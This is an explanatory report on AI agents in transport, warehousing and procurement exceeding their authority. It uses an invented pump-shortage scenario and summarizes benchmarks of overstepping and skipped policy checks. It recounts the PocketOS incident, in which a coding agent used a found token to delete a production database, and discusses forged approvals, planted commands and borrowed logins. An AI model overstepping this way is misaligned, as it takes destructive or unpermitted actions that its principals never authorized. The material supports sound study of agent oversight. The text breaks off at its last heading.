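# When supply chain AI agents improvise: unclear authority in transportation, warehousing and procurement

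## Authority, access and improvisation in supply chain agents

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that chooses steps, such as sending a message or creating an order, and carries them out with tools. Companies that move and store goods have begun to use agents to track freight, assign stock to customers and buy supplies. The person or company an agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, this law concerns one party who acts for another and under the other's control. An employer who sends a clerk to buy envelopes is a principal, and so is a distributor that uses an agent to book trucks.

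A clerk knows many things that nobody wrote down, such as which shops the firm has an account with and that a sale on printers doesn't concern him. An agent has its instructions, its data and what its model infers from them. When a truck disappears from the tracking screen, or two customers want the same pallets, the instructions may not cover the situation. The agent then either stops and asks or chooses the next step itself.

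### The systems an agent works in

A transportation management system plans shipments, offers loads to carriers, tracks the trucks and checks the freight bills. It usually holds the routing guide, a shipper's ranked list of approved carriers and rates for each route. A warehouse management system records what stock is held and where, and directs the people or machines that pick and pack it. Before picking starts, it creates a reservation, a record that assigns stock to an order and may be firm or still open to change. A procurement system handles buying. An employee raises a requisition, an internal request that does not yet commit the company to a supplier. Once a manager approves the request, the company sends the supplier a purchase order, which can commit the company to buy.

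These three are backed by a company-wide system, usually called an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, that combines sales, stock, purchase and accounting records. Jack Dell'Accio, who runs the manufacturer Essentia Organic Mattress, told TechTarget that every sale, purchase order and shift in freight costs feeds his ERP system's purchasing projections, so they can change from one day to the next. Some ERP systems are less useful at the loading dock. S&P Global (2025) reported an industry complaint that most shippers have one built mainly for finance and planning staff.

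Agents already work in all of these. According to Transporeon, Jonah McIntire of the transport software company Trimble listed several in production in autumn 2025. They verify carriers' credentials, read rate tables out of contracts, schedule appointments and resolve service tickets. McKinsey's *Creating value from AI and digital capabilities in logistics operations* describes tracking agents that monitor shipments continuously and intervene when they detect a late delivery, a departure from the route or a possible theft. The procurement agents in PwC India's account, summarized in Express Computer's *Why most enterprise AI supply chain bets still aren't paying off*, go furthest. They consolidate purchase requests, negotiate with suppliers against a set price baseline and draft contracts.

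Much of the agents' commercial appeal comes from connecting separate systems. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, argue that people now have to interpret a warning in one system and act on it in another, and that agents can cut the time from detection to response from days to minutes. (Metzger works for SAP, which sells ERP systems.) Connecting the systems complicates the question of authority, because a company may have settled who can do what inside each system without deciding whether a tracking alert in one is a good enough reason for a purchase in another.

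### One late truck

The following cases all use one invented company, a pump distributor. It has 320 pumps in stock. A hospital group has ordered 200 and a wholesaler 250, and both orders are due to ship on Wednesday. A truck carrying 300 more is on its way. On Monday the truck stops reporting its position, and nobody at the distributor knows whether it has broken down or only its tracker has.

| | Pumps |
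|---|---|
| In stock | 320 |
| Hospital group's order | 200 |
| Wholesaler's order | 250 |
| Shortfall on Wednesday without the truck | 130 |
| On the truck | 300 |
| Left over if the truck arrives in time | 170 |

Filling either customer's order completely leaves the other 130 pumps short. The wholesaler gets 120 if the hospital group's order ships complete, and the hospitals get 70 if the wholesaler's does.

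The distributor runs three agents. The transportation agent may spend $5,000 per load. The warehouse agent can see and change reservations. The procurement agent may spend $25,000 per purchase order. The two spending limits are clear about how much the agents may spend, but not about what they may spend it on. They don't specify whether the transportation agent may pay for a second truck to fetch the load from the first, or whether the procurement agent may buy replacement pumps when the distributor has in effect already bought the originals, which may be sitting in a lay-by forty miles away.

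### Access and authority

An agent's access is what its accounts and tools let it do, and its authority is what the principal has permitted, which may be less. The transportation agent's login might let it offer a load to any carrier in the database, while the distributor expects it to stay within the routing guide.

In conventional business software, access and authority mostly match. An administrator gives each role a set of permissions, and a clerk whose role does not include releasing payments has no button for it. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with language-model agents, which receive much of their authority through ordinary, ambiguous sentences. Their test environment deliberately leaves the forbidden action available, on the principle that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. A company can narrow the gap between access and authority by programming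 the software to reject bookings over $5,000, for example, but it cannot program in an instruction to get the load moving at reasonable cost.

An action outside the agent's authority is an overstep, whether or not it causes harm. Zhang and colleagues' paper opens with an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some messages. They were promotions and she loses nothing of value, but she had only asked for a list. Harmless oversteps like this still matter because the agent had no more permission to delete promotions than it would have had to delete a contract, and a company that looks only at losses will be late to notice that its agents exceed their authority.

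An agent can overstep its authority by accessing data as well as by taking action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task did not require a call, from data overreach, such as reading a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A transportation agent that looked up the location of a driver's private phone would be committing data overreach.

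### Improvisation, error and manipulation

An agent improvises, as the word is used here, when it tries to finish its task by taking a step that its instructions neither prescribe nor clearly permit. Improvising doesn't always exceed the agent's authority. Suppose the distributor's instructions mention only the tracking feed, and the transportation agent finds the feed dead and messages the carrier's dispatch desk. Few managers would mind that improvisation. If the agent then spends $4,800 to hire a carrier that isn't in the routing guide, the price is under the limit, but nobody has decided whether the agent has the authority to make the hire.

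Software researchers have found the same behaviour in coding agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) uses "overeager" for agents that take steps that make sense for the goal but that the user never authorized, and it classes the risk as one of authorization rather than capability. In one example, three out of four coding agents asked to tidy up destroyed an old configuration file.

Plain error, by contrast, is a permitted step that goes wrong. An agent might book an approved carrier for Thursday when the load has to move on Wednesday, or order 3,000 pumps instead of 300. Bad data also causes errors. KESQ's *The rise of agentic AI in supply chains*, an article produced by the logistics company AMS Fulfillment, gives the hypothetical example of a sensor that reports 500 jackets on an empty shelf, which leads an agent to accept orders that nobody can fill. That agent may be entirely within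 its authority, so better sensors would help where clearer permissions would not.

Manipulation involves an outsider who wants the agent to misbehave. For example, an outsider might forge a message from the carrier to get the agent to release the load to a different truck. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of manipulation from the everyday pressures in their test: planted text that directly commands a forbidden action, and a forged policy or approval that makes the agent's authority look wider than it is. Both call for security measures. Improvisation can happen without an attacker, and in matched tasks the agents overstepped more often under everyday pressure than under planted commands.

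These categories overlap a little. An agent that looks for a carrier outside the routing guide bypasses any vetting the company did before listing its carriers, so its improvisation can lead to fraud if the carrier with a truck available that night is a thief.

Missing permission is also easy to confuse with missing information. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios, gives models separate answers for the two. An agent that finds two files with the same name needs information, while an agent about to delete a file permanently may know every fact and still need approval. On Monday the distributor's agent lacks both. The carrier can tell it where the truck is, but only the distributor can authorize it to hire another. An agent that lacks permission should escalate, which means stopping to put the decision to a named person with the authority to make it.

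### Silence, conflict and changed facts

Authority is unclear when the instructions are silent, when they conflict, or when they rest on facts that have changed. At the distributor:

- Silence: nobody has written down whether the $5,000 may go to a carrier outside the routing guide.
- Conflict: a standing rule puts hospitals first, and this morning the sales manager promised the wholesaler all 250 pumps.
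- Changed facts: a manager approved a rush purchase on Monday because the truck was missing, and on Tuesday the truck turns up.

The three headings are a simplification. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on 44 documented cases and earlier research, list 14 situations that lead agents to exceed their authority. Some of these, such as a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the proper route, have more to do with incentives than with unclear wording. But the causes that a principal can address by writing better instructions mostly fit under the three headings.

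Some omissions in an instruction are riskier than others. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that manage servers, found that agents can recover from vague wording about what to do when there is only one possible target. It traces most actions on the wrong target, or on too many targets, to instructions that don't name the target. "Sort out the pump delivery" is vague, but if only one truck is missing, an agent can work out which delivery is meant. "Free up some stock" is worse when two orders hold the stock, because it doesn't specify which order to take it from.

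Conflicts between instructions are often hard to notice because each instruction is sensible on its own. Zhang and colleagues describe cases where a standing setting conflicts with a current request, as with the sales manager's promise, and cases where no available option meets all the goals and nobody has ranked them. The distributor faces the second kind once the truck is gone and it cannot ship both orders complete on Wednesday. Nobody there made a mistake in setting those goals, because they were compatible on Sunday.

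Changed facts are probably the hardest of the three to notice, because the instruction is clear and was right when somebody wrote it. Zhang and colleagues' list includes an expired directive that still seems to apply, although the agent could find a sign that circumstances have changed. The medical shipping company Mercury had a milder version of this problem with an internal chatbot. Its chief executive, Josh Medow, told TechTarget that the first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones. He said it became reliable only after he cut it off from the company's wider data and rebuilt it on verified, current documents. Outdated files are a bigger problem for an agent, which can act on them by booking a truck, than for a chatbot that only gives a wrong answer.

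Pochampally's results are somewhat encouraging. Models given written rules followed them almost perfectly, and problems arose where the user had left the delegation ambiguous. That favours work on improving the instructions. Such work helps more when instructions are silent or conflicting than when facts have changed, because a model that reliably follows rules will also follow outdated ones.

### Why fixed automation met the problem less often

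Supply chains used automation long before language models. FedEx's *Agentic AI* describes traditional automation as fixed rules for repetitive tasks. In a typical example from the KESQ article, the system reorders 500 units when stock falls below a set level. If the supplier has none left, the system sends the order anyway, and the order stalls. An agent starts from a goal, such as keeping the product in stock at a fair price, so when the usual supplier can't fill the order, it finds another and places the order itself.

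Software that follows a fixed rule does nothing beyond that rule, so the question of whether it has authority to do more never comes up. An older tracking system at the distributor would have raised an alert on Monday and done nothing else. Someone in the transport office would then have made the phone calls, knowing which carriers the company trusted, how much the boss would agree to pay and whom to wake at night. People settled questions of authority in conversation and often left no record, so an agent given the same job receives only what was written down.

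Fixed automation can also fail when facts change. If a supplier can no longer deliver, a rule can keep sending it the same order every night until somebody looks. But this kind of failure is predictable, because the company can read the rule to see what will happen next.

Chris Burchett of the software supplier Blue Yonder told TechTarget that agents remain limited in conditions they weren't programmed for, and that it is "still early days" for their reasoning. He may be right about the quality of their decisions, but that doesn't mean agents stop when they meet such conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents overstepped in about one run in five.

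### How much freedom companies give

Published figures on the use of agents vary widely. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries and four industries for its 2026 report. According to MHL News, 22% of their organizations had piloted or implemented AI agents in the supply chain, up from 16% in 2025. A year earlier, the Capgemini Research Institute (2025) surveyed the same number of people, all directors or above at organizations with revenue over $1 billion. If the newer panel is similar, the 22% describes large companies. The figure also combines pilots, which could be as small as a trial in one depot, with finished systems.

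Other surveys give different figures. HFS Research (2026) and the services company Genpact asked 242 senior supply chain leaders about AI of any kind and found that 13% had deployed it in at least one area and 25% were at the pilot stage. In a November 2025 survey of North American organizations by the software company ORTEC, 42% had not begun to explore agents, according to MHL News' *42% of Logistics Leaders Still Holding Back on Agentic AI*. Adoption was far higher in a survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory and the warehouse equipment maker Mecalux, where 56% reported agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration, according to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*.

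That is two and a half times Capgemini's share, even though it is for a more demanding stage of adoption. Differences in who responded explain some of the gap, and "agentic" is a loose term that a warehouse manager may apply to software a researcher would call automation. About three in four of the applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Use seems to be recent and growing, but no particular percentage seems reliable enough to depend on.

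The surveys agree more on how much freedom agents should have. Only 25% of Capgemini's executives expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025, even as use rose, and 84% wanted people to keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions. Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations* reports that 22% of organizations across industries were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy, based on a survey of 545 executives. Trucknews' *Survey* reports that 31% of carriers in the Trimble survey favoured AI automation with minimal manual input.

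In August 2025 Indago, a research community of supply chain and logistics executives, asked its members how much autonomy they would be comfortable giving an agent in their transportation operations. Talking Logistics' *Can We Really Trust and Control AI?* reports that none chose full autonomy, 65% preferred semi-autonomous systems in which people approve exceptions, and 35% wanted the agent only to make proposals. This is decent evidence that executives were cautious, but poor evidence that they were unanimous in rejecting full autonomy. The article does not give the number of respondents, and the rounded percentages could come from as few as 17 people. Even if those 17 were a random sample, about one in six executives overall could be comfortable with full autonomy without any appearing in the sample. The survey also predates the agents now on sale.

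Managers' willingness to let agents act without approval depends heavily on the kind of action. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, agents made decisions without human approval on inventory movements in 51% of the agentic applications and on data corrections in 42%. They could make commitments to customers in 22% and financial decisions in 12%. By that measure, the distributor's warehouse agent is ordinary, but its procurement agent, which can spend $25,000, is rather unusual. However, one action can belong to more than one category. Moving 130 pumps from the wholesaler's reservation to the hospital group's is an inventory movement in the warehouse system, but it also breaks a promise to a customer.

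David Vallejo of SAP similarly told TechTarget that businesses want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies and affect commitments to customers, but can let the system make many lesser decisions alone. Medow, for example, would not leave AI to handle a delayed flight on a shipment from Boston to London, a problem much like the distributor's on Monday. It might require finding other carriers, weighing the customer's options, updating the customs broker and telling the recipient.

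Most of Indago's executives preferred an arrangement in which people approve the exceptions, but this depends on somebody or something recognizing an exception first. If the transportation agent hires an unlisted carrier for $4,800 and the pumps arrive on Wednesday morning, the system may show a load delivered on time and under the limit, with nothing for anyone to approve.

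## How often AI agents exceed what they were asked to do

The distributor could not tell from its own records how often its agents overstep, because an unauthorized hire can look like any other load. Researchers avoid this problem by running agents in simulated workplaces, where they can specify in advance what the agents must not do. The test closest to the distributor's situation is AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026.

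### How AuthorizationBench defines an overstep

Each task in AuthorizationBench has what Zhang and colleagues call an authorization contract. It consists of an instruction (the user's request in ordinary words), a list of completion criteria, and a list of out-of-authorization actions, which the user has not permitted. The agent sees only the instruction. A run counts as complete if the agent meets at least one criterion and as an overstep if it takes at least one unpermitted action, so one run can be both.

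In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but first it posts a reply on the forum from the user's account that includes some of her sensitive code. She had only given it permission to read the forum.

Zhang and colleagues based the first 44 tasks on real cases collected from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. They made another 242 by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent in an existing task, one at a time. Language models wrote most of the material. Two people then reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks. One approved all 35, and the other approved 33.

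The researchers tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before acting, and in three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. They ran every task once in each of the 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs.

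Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. A person labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 97 of the overstep labels. In one disagreement, a user had asked the AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. The person called that an overstep and the model did not, and reasonable managers would probably disagree about it too.

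### What the agents did

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The model generally mattered more than the harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A company that has tested a model in one product therefore can't assume the same rate in another.

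Across the 24 configurations, task completion and overstepping were uncorrelated. The agents completed 92.2% of the tasks, and 19.1% of the completed runs contained an overstep, almost exactly the overall rate. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and overstepped the most. A distributor that picks its transportation agent by the share of loads it gets moving therefore learns nothing about whether the agent will follow the routing guide.

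Zhang and colleagues also compared runs under different conditions. For the last two comparisons, they used matched pairs of tasks that differed in only one respect.

| Condition | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure (87 pairs) | 23.5% |
| Malicious pressure (same pairs) | 17.6% |
| Overstep causes direct harm (91 pairs) | 17.9% |
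| Overstep causes no direct harm (same pairs) | 20.8% |

The overall rate stayed flat as reasoning effort increased, but the rates for individual models moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant, so raising the reasoning setting may make an agent better or worse behaved, depending on the model.

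The gap between ordinary and malicious pressure is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was in the same direction in all four models. This may be because developers have trained models to recognize planted commands but have put less work into preparing them for hurried colleagues or awkward procedures. Even so, the 17.6% rate under malicious pressure is concerning.

The difference between the rates of harmful and harmless oversteps could well be chance. A cruder calculation that treats every run as independent makes it look significant, but the 24 runs of a task share one scenario, so Zhang and colleagues rightly prefer the more cautious calculation. The results give managers little reason to expect that an agent will take more care over a $25,000 purchase order than over a status message. Unauthorized purchases and payments count as direct harm in this test, but the results pool them with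 nine other kinds of harm.

Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration and found that 24.3% of agent-task pairings produced at least one overstep. If each run had carried an independent 19% chance of an overstep, the figure would have been about 47%. The oversteps were evidently concentrated in particular pairings, where the agent tended to repeat the same behaviour. A company that tests its agents before using them is more likely to catch repeated oversteps like these than isolated ones.

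### Pressures that logistics work would produce

Zhang and colleagues list 14 triggers, 12 of which are ordinary pressures. Expired instructions, unranked goals and conflicting settings already appeared in the late truck example. Several others would come up in any transport office or warehouse. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | How it could arise at the distributor |
|---|---|
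| A phrase has two reasonable readings | "Cover the hospital order" could mean reserving pumps for it or buying more |
| Information from another session looks relevant | The agent's notes on an old delay contain an unlisted carrier's rate, and it books from them |
| A large volume of material buries an early detail | The routing guide bars one carrier from hospital deliveries on page 2, and the agent has since read 40 pages of rates |
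| Something outside the task sits next to it | While checking pumps, the agent sees that hoses are low and reorders them |
| The proper route takes more steps than a shortcut | Vetting a new carrier takes a day of forms, while offering it the load takes one message |
| Software has changed and its manual hasn't | An update makes reservations firm by default, so the agent can no longer undo a trial allocation |
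| Someone without authority makes an overstep sound reasonable | The wholesaler's buyer writes that the sales manager surely wouldn't mind if the pumps went out tonight |

The last of these may be the most common in freight, where customers, brokers and drivers ask for exceptions all day. Unlike someone who forges an approval, the buyer may honestly believe what he writes, and a security filter would have no reason to stop his message.

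The comparison with malicious attacks pools the ordinary pressures, so it doesn't show which of them is the most dangerous. Each task also includes only one trigger, while the distributor's agents might face four on Monday morning.

### From a test rate to a company's rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That rate applies to tasks like theirs, each of which is based on a case where an agent had already overstepped and puts some pressure on the agent to do so again. Most of a tracking agent's work is asking where trucks are and updating arrival times, which gives it no reason to exceed its authority.

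Suppose the distributor moves 1,000 loads a month and 20 of them produce a situation like those in the test. At a rate of 19.2%, its agents would overstep about four times a month, or on 0.4% of loads. If 200 loads produced such situations, the agents would overstep about 38 times. The share of difficult loads matters as much as the benchmark's rate, and a company can estimate that share from its own log of exceptions.

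The sandbox deliberately leaves the forbidden actions possible, so its rate also doesn't apply to actions that a company's software blocks, such as a booking over a set limit. The sandbox is closer to the case of the unlisted carrier, because the distributor's system doesn't block that hire either.

Other features of the test probably make its rate too low. The judge looked only for the actions on each task's list, so it missed any other overstep. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, while the pump shortage lasts from Monday to Wednesday and would give an agent more chances to overstep. The simulated user answered whenever an agent asked, and runs in which the agent asked before finishing had fewer oversteps. The distributor's transport manager goes home at six, so an agent working later might get no answer.

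Logistics is not among the ten domains. The closest is e-commerce, with 34 tasks such as purchases, checkouts and returns, followed by finance, with 28. A purchasing department does some of the same things, but a shopper with a saved credit card has no routing guide, reservations or sales manager's promises to consider.

An authorization contract also requires somebody to know where the boundary is. The woman with the compilation error did not want her agent posting on the forum, even though her instruction didn't mention it. The distributor, by contrast, has no settled view on unlisted carriers, so there is no correct answer to score its agent against. AuthorizationBench measures how well agents infer a limit that the principal has in mind but hasn't fully expressed, so it can't measure how they behave when the principal has never thought about the limit, which is perhaps just as common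 in a busy company.

The 19.2% figure is therefore a poor forecast of incidents per load, but it is good evidence that current agents often exceed limits their principal would have set, and that neither a more capable model nor more reasoning will reliably fix the problem.

### Correct results without the required checks

An agent can also take a permitted action without checking that the conditions for it are met. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated airline customer service. The airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says he booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The customer is telling the truth, so the final record is correct and an ordinary test would pass the agent.

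Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM found such cases with a program that turns a written policy into code. For each change an agent made to a booking, the code determined which facts the policy required. They then searched the log of the run for an earlier lookup that supplied those facts. The customer's own statement did not count. If the lookup was missing but the final record was still right, they recorded a near miss.

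They tested six models on 50 tasks, four times each. Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record were near misses. Agents most often skipped checking whether a flight was still available before moving a passenger onto it. Agents also tended to rely on the payment method in the original booking, which might no longer have been valid. The distributor's agent would make the same mistake if it relied on last year's insurance certificate to book an approved carrier.

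Models that broke the policy less often did not reliably have fewer near misses, so counting visible violations is not enough without checking the steps an agent took. The range deserves some caution because it comes from one set of airline tasks and from models that developers have since replaced. The results also depend on which model writes the search code. When a different model wrote it, the code flagged near misses in 17% of one agent's runs, while a person had found them in 7%. The code used for the published range matched the person's labels exactly on about 400 runs.

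Later work suggests that the problem extends to other models and to retail. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar definition to each change rather than each run. In runs that ended correctly, a plain agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. A system that guided the agent through the whole procedure reduced these rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. None of these rates are comparable with the 8% to 17%, because one run can contain several changes.

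The count also depends on how strictly a researcher reads the rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with perfect scores by an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. In 11 instances, the agent had done a sum itself instead of using the calculator tool, as its instructions required. A transport manager would care about a skipped insurance check but might not mind the unused calculator unless an agent got a sum wrong on a freight bill.

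Whether an agent exceeds its authority by skipping a check depends on how its permission is worded. If a distributor allows bookings only with carriers whose insurance the agent has confirmed that day, an agent that books without confirming has exceeded its authority, even if the carrier turns out to be insured. If the instructions list the check only as good practice, an agent that skips it has been careless but has stayed within its authority.

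More detailed instructions do not automatically solve this problem. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents that had a long company handbook to follow, and describes several ways they failed to follow it. Some agents skipped a check and carried on as if it had passed. Others ran the check, retrieved every fact they needed and then ignored the result. Still others let a confidently worded message override a standing rule. In one personnel task, the handbook named the two people who would send notice of a dismissal. The agent's message came from somebody else, so the agent should have put the matter on hold and escalated it.

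This seems to conflict with Pochampally's finding that models follow written rules almost perfectly. The most likely explanation is that his scenarios are short, while a handbook gives an agent many pages to keep in mind through a task of many steps. The analysis in *HANDBOOK.md* covers failed runs, so it shows how agents go wrong but not how often. Still, a routing guide with its appendices is more like a handbook than a short scenario, so the distributor shouldn't expect near-perfect compliance just because it has written a rule down.

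### PocketOS: a documented improvisation

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. An AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays an account from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. An AI agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for a workaround instead of stopping, and found a token (a stored key that lets software log in without a person) that was unrelated to the job. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion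 took nine seconds.

Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, so it overstepped when it improvised a deletion to finish its task. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that it had no such instruction and writes that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. An executive at the data-protection company Commvault writes in an ITPro opinion piece, *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*, that no malicious outsider is thought to have been involved.

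The incident also shows that an agent's access can far exceed its authority. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account, and he concedes that Railway's setup process had not made the narrower options obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions sent directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect at once.

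Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone and that the most recent usable backup was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab writes that Railway kept separate disaster backups and has since recovered all the data. Railway has an interest in that account, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that PocketOS got its data back. The data loss seems to have been temporary, but the incident did disrupt the rental companies.

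Much of the coverage focused on what some called the agent's confession. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why it acted, because a language model asked angrily about a deleted database will write a plausible apology whatever led to the deletion. The command that Railway received and the permissions on the token are much better evidence.

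Railway has since changed its system so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. Fewer mistakes in a supply chain can be undone this way. The distributor could cancel a mistaken reservation on Monday night, but once a truck has left with the wholesaler's pumps, the distributor no longer has them to send to the hospitals.

### The incident record

The PocketOS case is unusually well documented because the founder complained in public, the hosting company replied and both described the technical details. Other reports are harder to classify as errors or oversteps. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. The deletion may have been a plain error if someone had asked the agent to clear space on that server, but it was an overstep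 if the agent's job was only to label files.

Some larger collections of cases come from companies with something to sell. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers find that number alarming. A count of damage also mixes oversteps with plain errors, and 188 cases can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many agents were at work and for how long. The Commvault executive may be right that more incidents like PocketOS are inevitable, but his company also sells recovery from that kind of loss.

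None of these accounts documents an overstep in freight, warehousing or purchasing. The missing pumps are invented, and so is the faulty sensor in the KESQ article. This doesn't show that logistics agents behave better than coding agents. Zhang and colleagues warn that their 44 cases, all from public English-language sources, may reflect which failures people choose to share. People have less reason to post about an unlisted carrier that delivers on time than about a deleted database that takes customers offline.

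## A transportation agent without an approved source or carrier

On Monday afternoon the transportation agent has two approved sources for the truck's location, the carrier's own feed and a tracking service that the distributor pays for. Both stopped updating at 11:40, perhaps because they rely on the same device in the cab. The carrier's dispatch desk hasn't answered the agent's message. The agent still has to give the warehouse an arrival time, and its instructions don't mention any other source.

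### Five ways to look for the truck

The agent could start by reading a public web page, such as a state's list of road closures. This requires very little authority because anyone may read the page and the agent discloses nothing. The page may be out of date or contain planted text telling agents to do something else, but most managers would accept those risks. A closure on the truck's route would suggest why the truck might be late, but it wouldn't confirm that the truck is late.

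The agent could also type the shipment number into an outside website that offers to track freight from many carriers. This would disclose shipment information as well as retrieve it. The number might be enough to bring up the customer's name and delivery address, which the distributor may have promised to keep confidential. The site's terms might forbid automated queries, or let its owner keep and sell whatever visitors type in.

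Thieves can use shipment details to steal cargo. According to The Trucker's *Organized crime drives surge in high-value cargo theft* (2025), the theft-monitoring service CargoNet saw criminals collect information about loads that legitimate carriers were already hauling, including the names of the carrier, the broker (a company that hires carriers to move other companies' goods) and the people handling the load at each. Nobody had hired these criminals to haul anything, but they posed as company staff and sent drivers to false addresses. One shipment number wouldn't be enough for that, but it could help a thief sound convincing.

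Messaging the driver is more direct, because he probably knows better than anyone where the truck is. Asking him seems reasonable if the carrier supplied his number for this delivery, but if the agent found his private number somewhere else, the search itself may have exceeded its authority. The driver also can't easily tell the agent's message from a thief's, and a distributor that texts drivers from unfamiliar numbers teaches them to answer strangers. Because he works for the carrier, asking where he is is safer than telling him to wait at the next truck stop.

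The agent also finds an old email in the shared mailbox with a username and password for the carrier's customer portal. The carrier issued them to an employee who has since left the distributor. The login still works, but the agent has no authority to use it without the distributor's permission and probably the carrier's too, since the carrier gave the login to one person. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used a credential it had found. A portal may let users change a delivery address as well as track a shipment, and carriers have good reason to worry about unfamiliar logins. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) warns that thieves have been breaking into the systems of brokers and carriers since at least 2024.

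Finally, suppose the tracking site shows that the truck will arrive at 7 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent could show this time to the transport manager and mark it as unconfirmed, or it could enter it in the distributor's system as the arrival time. Many people would then act on it. In Logistics Viewpoints' *The AI-Powered Operating Layer Has Arrived*, Matt Elenjickal, who runs the tracking company FourKites, explains that many departments start from the same shipment data. For example, production planners adjust their schedules to arrival times, and customer service needs an order's status to answer a penalty claim. He wants agents to pass such data along without the manual steps in between, including verifying a report.

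That saves time when the data is right. If 7 a.m. is wrong, the warehouse staffs a dock for nothing and customer service assures the hospital group that its pumps are coming. By Monday evening the same guess appears in three systems, and anyone who compares them may think they confirm one another.

### Reading, disclosing, logging in and relying

These options call for four different permissions.

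| What the agent does | Read | Disclose | Log in | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a road-closure page | Yes | | | |
| Enters the shipment number on an outside site | Yes | Yes | | |
| Messages the driver and reads his reply | Yes | Yes | | |
| Uses the login from the mailbox | Yes | | Yes | |
| Enters an unconfirmed arrival time | | | | Yes |

The distributor can grant any of these without the others. It might let the agent read any public page but rely only on what the carrier's dispatcher confirms. It might also let the agent give the shipment number only to the carrier, which already has it. An instruction such as "you may search the web" permits reading but leaves unclear what the agent may disclose, because searching for the hospital group's name and the truck's route reveals both to the search company.

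The instruction "Use approved sources only" has a similar problem. The carrier's portal may be an approved source, and an agent could easily conclude that using any working login to it is allowed.

Whether an agent may rely on an answer should also depend on how it will use that answer. An unconfirmed arrival time may be good enough for keeping a dock free for an hour, but it's a poor reason to spend several thousand dollars. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* describes a logistics agent that mistakes a data lag for a late shipment. It authorizes air freight at significant cost, and the original shipment arrives on time. The example is a law firm's hypothetical, but the mistake is easy to make.

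That agent treated missing data as evidence of a delay, which it could have done without consulting an unapproved source, disclosing anything or borrowing a login. Whether it also exceeded its authority depends on whether the company allowed air freight for any late shipment or only for delays the carrier had confirmed. On Monday the distributor's agent has received no position from the truck since 11:40, but that doesn't yet show that the truck is late.

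### What Mercury's approach would solve

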